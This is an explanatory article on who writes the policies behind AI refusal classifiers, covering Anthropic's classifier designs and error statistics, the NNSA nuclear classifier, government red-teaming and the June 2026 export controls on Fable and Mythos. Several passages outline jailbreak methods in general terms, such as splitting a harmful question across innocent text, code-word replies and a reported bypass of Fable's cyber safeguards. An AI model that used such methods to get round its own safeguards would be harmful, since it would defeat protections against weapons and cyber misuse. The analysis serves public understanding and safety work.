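# Who should write the policy behind safeguards that governments and AI labs build together

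## What is a refusal classifier, and what does its policy decide?

A refusal classifier is a small AI system that checks what a user asks a larger model, or what the larger model is about to answer, and decides whether the larger model may respond. Companies that sell access to the most capable language models use them in the few fields where a good answer could help someone do grave harm, chiefly cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Much of the knowledge in these fields is dual use, meaning that it has both harmless and harmful uses. For example, a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may both need to grow the same pathogen.

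Each classifier is based on a policy, a set of written rules about what to block and what to allow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version a constitution. Companies write these policies, but government bodies in the United States and Britain now take part in building the safeguards based on them. This is called co-development, in which a government body shapes a company's safeguard by supplying knowledge or tests, or by making demands.

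The policy can be the main difference between two products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Whoever writes Fable's policy therefore decides what most people can get from the model.

### One request, step by step

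*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifier system. Suppose a student asks a chatbot why nobody should mix bleach with ammonia. An input classifier first gives the question a score, roughly the probability that the request is harmful. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system blocks the question. The student's question scores low, so the main model begins to answer. After every token (a word or piece of a word), an output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer.

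The company decides what the user sees after a classifier flags a request. The simplest response is a refusal. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it instead sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user about the switch. The company also began to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days for safety purposes, so it has a record even of requests that no classifier flagged. Anthropic combines classifiers with access controls, safety training of the main model and monitoring after the fact.

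Anthropic has since replaced the two-classifier design, which was vulnerable to two families of jailbreak (prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers scattered pieces of a harmful question through innocent text, or had the model reply in code words, so that neither the question nor the answer looked harmful on its own. The replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the question. In tests by red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults, it roughly halved the rate of serious breaches.

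It also used 50% more computing than the old pair. Anthropic therefore put a filter that needs little computing in front of it. The filter is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a harm score from the main model's internal activity. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges on to the larger classifier, and the final decision used a weighted average of the two scores. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a domain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

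### From written rules to a trained classifier

The rules are written in ordinary language. In Sharma and colleagues' example for chemical weapons, the harmless entries include "explaining high-school chemistry" and listing common medications, while the harmful entries include purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. Each entry is a category, a named class of content or use.

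The classifier learns these categories from generated examples. Anthropic gives the categories to a language model that has had no training in refusing, and that model writes questions to fit each one, then harmful and harmless answers. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples or wrap them in known jailbreak techniques. Engineers add everyday harmless requests and fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. One line of the constitution can thus produce a great many training examples, all of which reflect how the generating model interpreted that line. If a rule is vague, the training settles its meaning, and the people who wrote it may not notice how.

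The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of prohibited content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier with openly published weights, argues that a taxonomy of harms can label data, but that fixing a boundary requires stating both what is prohibited and what is permitted. Its constitution names contexts to protect, such as journalism, historical discussion and support for victims. Anthropic's experience also suggests that the permitted list matters. Its first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then greatly lengthened the list of harmless content, recalibrated the thresholds and made the training data more varied. The improved method reduced wrongful refusals to about 1.74% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. A version that covered only chemical weapons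 added just 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

Engineers set the threshold after training. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while wrongful refusals stayed under fixed caps. The caps allowed wrongful refusals to rise by half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and by five points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Engineers can find the best pair by experiment, but the company has to set the caps by judging how many innocent people it is willing to turn away.

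A policy can go through this loop again after release. Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then rewrote the constitution to add detailed exemptions for benign uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. They also checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research requests. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

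### How to count the errors

Three measures describe how well a classifier does, and people often confuse them. The counts below are invented.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 999,500 | 999,510 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 500 out of a million, or 0.05%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 90 out of 590, or about 15%.

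A classifier can catch nine in ten dangerous requests, wrongly flag only one harmless request in two thousand, and still be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because dangerous requests are rare. These mistakes are a nuisance if a flag only means that a weaker model answers, but if a person reads the flagged conversations or the company reports the users, most of the people affected will have done nothing wrong.

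Companies often accept more false positives on purpose. Suppose engineers lower the threshold until the classifier catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests, and this raises false positives to 5,000. Precision drops below 2%. The additional harmless requests that get blocked are part of what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin, meaning requests the company blocks even though they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

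Anthropic's web summary of the newer system gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define the same figure as the share of all queries refused. Harmful requests are so rare that the two rates can hardly differ by much, but neither is enough to determine the system's precision.

All three measures depend on each request already being labelled harmful or harmless, and that label comes from the policy. Better statistics would not remove this dependence. In its August 2026 account, Anthropic describes a false positive as a classifier firing on content that is out of scope. Professional virology was still in scope then, so sending a vaccine researcher's question to the weaker model would count as a correct detection, however innocent the work. A company can therefore report excellent error rates for a policy that many of its users think is far too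 broad.

### Six decisions in one policy

To ask who should write "the policy" is to ask about at least six decisions, which need not belong to the same people.

1. Which domain does the classifier cover? Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The last of these protects Anthropic's competitive position as well as the public, so a domain need not concern weapons at all.
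2. Which indicators count as signs of danger? Someone has to know what separates a student's question about reactors from a step towards a bomb. In some fields only people with secret knowledge can say.
3. How do the rules read? Two drafters who agree on the danger may still disagree on whether "restricted chemicals" takes in a common industrial solvent.
4. Where does the threshold lie? This is a separate choice from the scope of the rules, and the two can move in opposite directions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow the discovery of vulnerabilities in source code, which narrowed the scope, and at the same time widened the safety margin because the model had become more capable.
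5. What happens after a flag? Besides refusal, fallback and logging, a company can weaken the answer. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 at launch gave degraded responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Accounts can suffer too. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* the company may warn, throttle, suspend or terminate users whom it suspects of violations, though a block does not by itself count as one.
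6. Who may approve changes? For the August biology rewrite Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company. It named neither them nor the person who signed off.

The fifth decision, which sets the consequence, deserves more attention than it usually gets. With the same rules and threshold, a classifier is a mild product restriction if it triggers a fallback, but close to surveillance if it creates a file on the user.

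### How deeply a state can be involved

A government can take part in any of these decisions, to different degrees. It is least involved when officials only test a safeguard by attacking it and tell the company where it fails. A state body can also supply indicators, as the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. Drafting categories goes further, because officials then write what a rule covers. Setting thresholds may have wider effects, though it sounds more technical. An agency that demanded a 99% detection rate would in practice also be deciding how many harmless requests the company must turn away.

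Government involvement is heaviest when officials order changes. The closest case so far was in June 2026, when Anthropic retrained its cyber classifier while US export controls kept its newest models off the market. The directive restricted access by foreign nationals rather than ordering changes to the classifier, and the new classifier came out of the company's work with officials over the following two weeks.

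Testing has the longest history. In the United States it goes back to agreements that the US AI Safety Institute made with Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. NIST, the US standards agency, announced the agreements and said the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on safety improvements. The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic and OpenAI described the resulting work in September 2025.

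Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the government testers received: prototypes of the classifiers before release, versions of the models with no protection, direct access to classifier scores, and detailed content policy, down to specific prohibited requests. The testers used these to find several ways past the classifiers, including a universal jailbreak serious enough that Anthropic redesigned the architecture instead of fixing the single flaw. Cunningham and colleagues open their paper with weaknesses that closely resemble those Anthropic lists, and they thank both institutes for red-teaming, so government testing probably helped bring about the exchange classifier.

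In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It saw internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the company's monitoring models, and the two met roughly every week. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led the company to retrain parts of its classifiers. CAISI worked on a different problem, the security of ChatGPT Agent, and found a way for an attacker to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed that within one business day.

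OpenAI's account says the testers looked for biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies". The company defined misuse, and the government tested whether the safeguards blocked it. Testing can still affect what the classifier blocks, because the classifier is retrained after a successful attack, and some of the newly blocked requests will be harmless. By choosing where to attack, testers therefore influence where the classifier becomes stricter. But neither company's account describes officials adding a category or moving a threshold.

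The institutes have published little about this work. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes, to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help developers secure their systems, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) also refers readers to those posts. Even the British institute's judgement that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger reached the public through OpenAI. The posts are good evidence of what access the testers had, but the companies had every reason to present the work as a success, so the posts are much weaker evidence of whether the testers ever disputed what the policies cover.

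## How did the US nuclear weapons agency and Anthropic build a classifier together?

For the nuclear classifier, government officials told Anthropic what misuse looks like, whereas in the work with CAISI and UK AISI, the companies defined misuse and officials looked for ways past the safeguards. Anthropic could hardly have written the nuclear policy well alone, because many of the people who know which questions lead towards building a bomb work for governments and aren't allowed to discuss it.

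### From testing Claude to a list of warning signs

The work began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that they worked in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed no frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) had been placed in one before. The pilot ran into early 2025 and included the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

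The testers needed a secure setting because an expert who knows how real weapons work could disclose a secret just by typing a question into an ordinary chatbot. Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests, but it did not release any of the findings to the public. Outsiders therefore do not know whether Claude gave the testers real help with weapons or, if it didn't, how close it came.

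After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators based on what its red-teamers had learned. The indicators were meant to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

### A controlled list, not a classified one

Anthropic described the list to the magazine Wired as "controlled but not classified". Holders of controlled information must restrict who sees it, but readers don't need a security clearance. Classified information may go only to people with a clearance, and only on approved computers. If the NNSA had classified the list, few of Anthropic's engineers could have read it, and the company could hardly have run a classifier based on it on its commercial servers. A public list would have shown anyone planning to misuse Claude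 which questions to avoid. In its August 2025 announcement, Anthropic called it crucial that the agency wrote the list at a level it could share with the company's team.

American law makes such a list hard to write. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapons design can be "born secret", meaning secret from the moment someone writes it down, even if that person never saw a government document. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, an essay from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Similarly, if engineers at Anthropic had compiled their own detailed guide to dangerous questions from textbooks, they might not have been able to share it lawfully. The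 NNSA was in a better position because it knows which information is secret. It could name a topic as a warning sign without giving the physics behind it.

This compromise probably makes the classifier less effective. If some of the most telling signs of a serious weapons project are secret, they cannot be on the list, and the classifier has to rely on cruder signs. Nobody outside the agency can tell how much the agency left off the list.

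### From the list to a working classifier

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, but the company has not described this step in any detail. Its other classifiers learn from generated examples of each category, and this one may have too. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts (invented, not taken from users) to train and test the classifier. Anthropic's own account mentions using them only for testing.

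The test had to get round two obstacles. The NNSA could not hand over classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. So they worked with invented requests:

1. The NNSA supplied example prompts.
2. Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from them, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
3. The NNSA compared the classifier's scores with the label that each prompt should have received.
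4. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. Anthropic writes that the hardest part of the project was bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private company, not the technology.

Step 3 gave the NNSA more influence than a final inspection would have. The labels in this test record what the agency considers concerning, so each round of corrections moved the classifier closer to the agency's judgement, and a good score means agreement with the NNSA. That is probably the best available standard for the physics of weapons. It is weaker for a historian's question about the Manhattan Project or a campaigner's question about how close some country is to a bomb, because the dispute there is about what the public should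 be free to ask, and weapons experts have no special authority on that.

### What the test results imply

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios at first reported that the tool had mislabelled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful, then corrected the story, because 5.2% is the share of harmful conversations the classifier missed.

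Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of prompts of each kind, but the three percentages together reveal the proportions. Let *h* be the share of test prompts that were harmful. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal 5.2% of *h*:

0.052 × *h* = 0.038, which gives *h* ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of the test set was harmful, or roughly 220 harmful prompts and 80 benign ones in a set of 300. Twelve misses among about 230 harmful prompts, in a set of about 315, would reproduce the published percentages. With so many harmful prompts, the test gives a fair estimate of the detection rate on prompts of this kind, which is probably between 91% and 97%. It gives a much poorer estimate of the false alarm rate.

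The classifier made no errors on 80 benign prompts, but its true false positive rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance that the classifier gets all of *n* benign prompts right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a value of *p* remains plausible as long as this chance is at least 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 80 prompts it gives 3.75%, and the exact solution is about 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in every hundred benign questions would have had a 45% chance of making no mistakes on this test.

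Zero false positives on eighty benign prompts is too little evidence for Anthropic's inference that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". Evidence for a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign prompts without an error, which should not be hard to arrange when a language model writes the prompts. Even the 3.7% limit holds only if the test prompts resembled real questions, and Anthropic concedes that they were all either clearly benign or clearly concerning. The company also does not make clear whether the published figures come from new prompts or from ones already used to refine the classifier. If the prompts were reused, the figures would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

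How much this uncertainty matters depends on how rare real misuse is. Anthropic writes only that nuclear conversations are rare and publishes no figure for how many are harmful. If we guess that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, ten million conversations would include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them.

| False positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
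|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| 3.7% | 95 | about 370,000 | about 0.03% |

A reviewer would have to read more than 100 flagged conversations to find a harmful one at the lower rate, and about 3,900 at the higher rate.

Both rows probably understate precision, because they apply the false positive rate to every conversation on the service. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear energy, medicine and policy, and a classifier that wrongly flags a few of those will rarely flag a recipe or a spreadsheet. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand touches on nuclear matters and that false flags come only from these. Precision is then about 90% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 20% at 3.7%. The published test results are therefore compatible with flags that are mostly right or mostly wrong.

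### What happened on real traffic

By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its system for finding misuse. The company describes it as monitoring conversations and does not mention it refusing any. So at that stage it resembled a refusal classifier, except that a flag led to review instead of a blocked answer.

On real conversations, the classifier soon made a kind of error that it had not made in the test. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught the mistake with a second tool, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews many flagged conversations together. A single question about a country's nuclear weapons may look suspicious, but when many people ask similar questions in the same week, they are probably responding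 to the news.

The correction worked because nothing irreversible had happened before it. If the classifier had been blocking answers, reviewing flagged conversations in bulk would have come too late to help people who wanted to understand the news. The review also required Anthropic to process more of what its users had written. The surge shows why no single false positive rate can describe a classifier for long. The rate depends on what people are asking about, which a war can change overnight.

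Anthropic offers one example as evidence that the classifier catches real threats. The classifier flagged deliberately alarming prompts that some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know about it, had given Claude in a routine exercise. This is a fairer test than the synthetic prompts because the red-teamers were not writing for this classifier, but they were still employees playing attackers. Anthropic did not say how many prompts they wrote, and it reported no case of an outsider trying to get help with a weapon.

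### Who made each of the six decisions

| Decision | Who made it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Anthropic and the NNSA, by agreeing to work on nuclear risk | The subject and a one-sentence description of its limits |
| Indicators | The NNSA | That the list exists, and its purpose; none of the entries |
| Wording of the rules | Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams | Nothing |
| Threshold | Apparently Anthropic, with feedback from the NNSA on the scores | Only the error rates that resulted |
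| Consequence of a flag | Anthropic | Monitoring and grouped review; nothing on what happens to a user |
| Approval of changes | Unknown | That the NNSA's feedback shaped the versions before deployment |

The public description of the domain was too thin for even professional reporters to tell what it covered. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gave conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example of what the tool could block, although Anthropic had listed nuclear energy among the harmless subjects. *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025), in the trade publication Exchange Monitor, included radiological "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention them. They may well be on the list, since the NNSA also deals with radiological threats, but readers cannot check. A reactor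 engineering student who wanted to know whether Claude's monitors might flag her coursework had only a sentence or two of public description to consult.

The last row of the table matters most for the future of the category. An indicator list can grow one entry at a time, and no published rule requires either party to announce or explain an addition. The public also doesn't know whether the NNSA can insist on a change or Anthropic can refuse one. Nothing suggests that either has misused this freedom. The NNSA's remit is narrow, and nuclear weapons are about as clear a danger as any policy could name, so this is an easy case for leaving the details to experts. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend for a less clearly defined domain.

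### Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raised two objections in Wired. First, she said the project rests on an unsupported assumption about what models like Claude can do in the nuclear field. Anthropic replied that it tries to build safeguards before a risk arrives. It made the same case in its announcement, where it tied the project to models "becom[ing] more capable" and not to any finding that Claude was already dangerous.

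The unpublished test results would largely settle this dispute. If the NNSA's experts got useful weapons advice out of Claude, Khlaaf is wrong about the assumption. If they got nothing, the classifier is a precaution, and the indicators may reflect how experts imagine a dangerous conversation more than anything they saw. The Phillips case counts somewhat against her because it suggests that a capable reader can learn a lot about weapon design from public sources, and language models are trained on a great many of those. But a design on paper is still far from a weapon, which also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A precaution can be reasonable without proof of the danger if it does little harm. A monitor with few false flags would meet that condition, but the published test cannot show that this classifier has few.

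Khlaaf also objected to a private company having access to sensitive government data. She and the safety engineer Sofia Guerra develop this worry at length in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which criticises plans for a different use of AI, having language models draft licensing documents for nuclear plants. They argue that AI companies have no experience in classifying nuclear secrets, that a model trained on sensitive data will carry traces of it, and that attackers can extract those traces.

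This objection is weaker for the classifier. A plant licence may need real design data, whereas the NNSA deliberately kept classified information out of the list it gave Anthropic. Some of the worry remains, because a classifier trained on the list encodes it. Someone who could query the classifier freely and see its scores could work out roughly what the agency watches for. Guerra and Khlaaf also stress that attackers can get past any safeguard added to a language model. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for the nuclear classifier's resistance to jailbreaks, so the 94.8% figure applies to people who ask plainly.

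### The offer to other labs

Anthropic presented the project as a blueprint and promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also belong, so that any developer could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson also told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool itself. A lab that did this instead of building its own classifier with the NNSA would also adopt Anthropic's reading of the agency's list, including any mistakes in it.

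No other lab appears to have announced that it did either. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a programme to develop a shared understanding of nuclear threats, evaluations and countermeasures. It links to a news story about Anthropic's classifier but does not mention any member adopting it. The omission is only weak evidence that none has, because the Forum releases material from this work only after experts have reviewed it for dangerous information. Other labs may be using the indicators without saying so publicly. If so, one agency's unpublished list would influence what several companies watch for, and their users would have no way of knowing.

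### After the break with the government

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. The order covered the Energy Department, which is the NNSA's parent department. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) notes that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, one of the department's national laboratories, and that the government ended the agreement that let all three of its branches use Claude. A week after the order, an NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

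The joint work on the classifier may already have ended by then. Before the break, when Anthropic announced a broader scientific partnership with the Energy Department, it listed the classifier among "past projects".

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists among the defendants the Energy Department, which had helped the company build a safeguard seven months earlier, and the department's secretary, Chris Wright. A court later granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to the case documents listed by the legal news service Law360. An injunction can stop officials from enforcing an order, but it does not oblige an agency to resume voluntary work. Neither side seems to have said publicly whether the NNSA still advises Anthropic.

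Anthropic's later documents do not make clear what became of the classifier either. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests published in February 2026, still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, the section on weapons tests covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may still be using the nuclear classifier, since a company can stop testing a model for a danger but continue to monitor its users for it.

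The President's order covered what agencies use, and Anthropic runs the classifier itself, so the company could keep it going without the government. Updating the classifier would be harder, because the indicators came from tests on models from 2024. To repeat those tests on a newer Claude, the NNSA's experts would have to use the technology that the President had told them to give up.

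## What happened when the US government forced a change to a classifier in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that took Anthropic's two newest models off the market, and lifted the controls only after the company retrained its cyber classifier. In the nuclear project, by contrast, officials shared knowledge with Anthropic and the company decided how to use it.

### From release to shutdown

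Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had what the company called its strongest safeguards yet, while Mythos went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

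On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to the same source, at 1 p.m. on Friday officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

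Anthropic left the models up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a directive from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m., three days after its launch.

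The government hurt some of its own work. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which was using the latest Mythos, was among those affected. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had won access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days.

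On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 American companies and agencies but left the restrictions on Fable in place. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

### A private letter with worldwide reach

The government did not publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* inferred from news reports that the order was probably an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on exporting civilian technology with military uses. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell an individual company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It has sent them fairly regularly to American chip firms whose customers in China might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction.

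Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Just Security had guessed the instrument correctly, but the stated ground was different. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that might serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, and a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. He wrote that officials feared such services in China or Russia could use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

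The letter covered everyone who was not a citizen or lawful resident of the United States, including people from allied countries, whereas letters of this kind ordinarily concern particular customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, calls that reach unprecedented, because the military-intelligence regulation applies to listed countries.

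Lutnick's letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. The department's export bureau had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown points to a bill pending in Congress that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

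Commerce could answer that access to a model can amount to receiving it, since a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that export rules do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. That analogy is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories have copied abilities from its models this way. But a better cyber classifier would do little to reduce such copying.

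A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on that claim. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had meanwhile asked whether the department had followed the review and public notice that the act prescribes for emerging technologies. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked who would decide when access could resume. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

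An export licence is a crude tool for improving a safeguard, because it can keep a product from its users but doesn't set a standard for a classifier to meet. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that US officials told Anthropic the restrictions would end once it had dealt with their security concerns. The company therefore had to find out in private talks what would satisfy the officials.

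### The retrained classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it worked closely with the government on this. The new version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of that increase, so outsiders have a figure only for the benefit of the change.

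The 99% figure applies to only one technique, and Anthropic gives no figure for the variations an attacker would try next. Even with the original technique, a determined user could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give a slightly better than 50% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁶⁹). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might well catch someone who triggers the classifier dozens of times. The company also says that what gets through lacks the detail an attacker would need.

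CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had restricted the model. It tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so highly of the old safeguards, the department probably restricted Fable because of this one gap, or because of how Anthropic had responded to it, rather than because it considered the model poorly protected overall.

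The written policy apparently did not change. Anthropic says the technique gave access to a task inside its safety margin, so the classifier was already supposed to block it. Retraining made the classifier enforce that rule more strictly, which also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. Officials can therefore change what a model refuses without changing the written policy. Nobody has said whether the officials asked for a particular block rate or accepted the one Anthropic achieved.

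### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** Officials get models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's testers.
- **Fast reporting.** The company will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication.
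- **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on "shared government priorities" and set aside computing power for government tests and research.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Some of these promises restated work that Anthropic already did with CAISI, and none gives officials a vote on the classifier policy. The third is the vaguest, since the company did not say which priorities it meant. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). "Alignment" with US interests could cover much more than hacking.

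Anthropic also had strong reasons to agree. It had filed for a stock market listing, and Bove notes that investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's models at will. That threat did not end in July. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that when Lutnick approved the partial return of Mythos, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements.

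At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. The executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary reviews of frontier models before release, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane, argues that directives backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary scheme coercive in practice.

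### Two accounts of the same Friday

The administration complained about Anthropic's conduct as much as about the flaw. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote the next day that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails between Fable and the full cyber abilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that Sacks denied any link to the company's earlier disputes with the administration.

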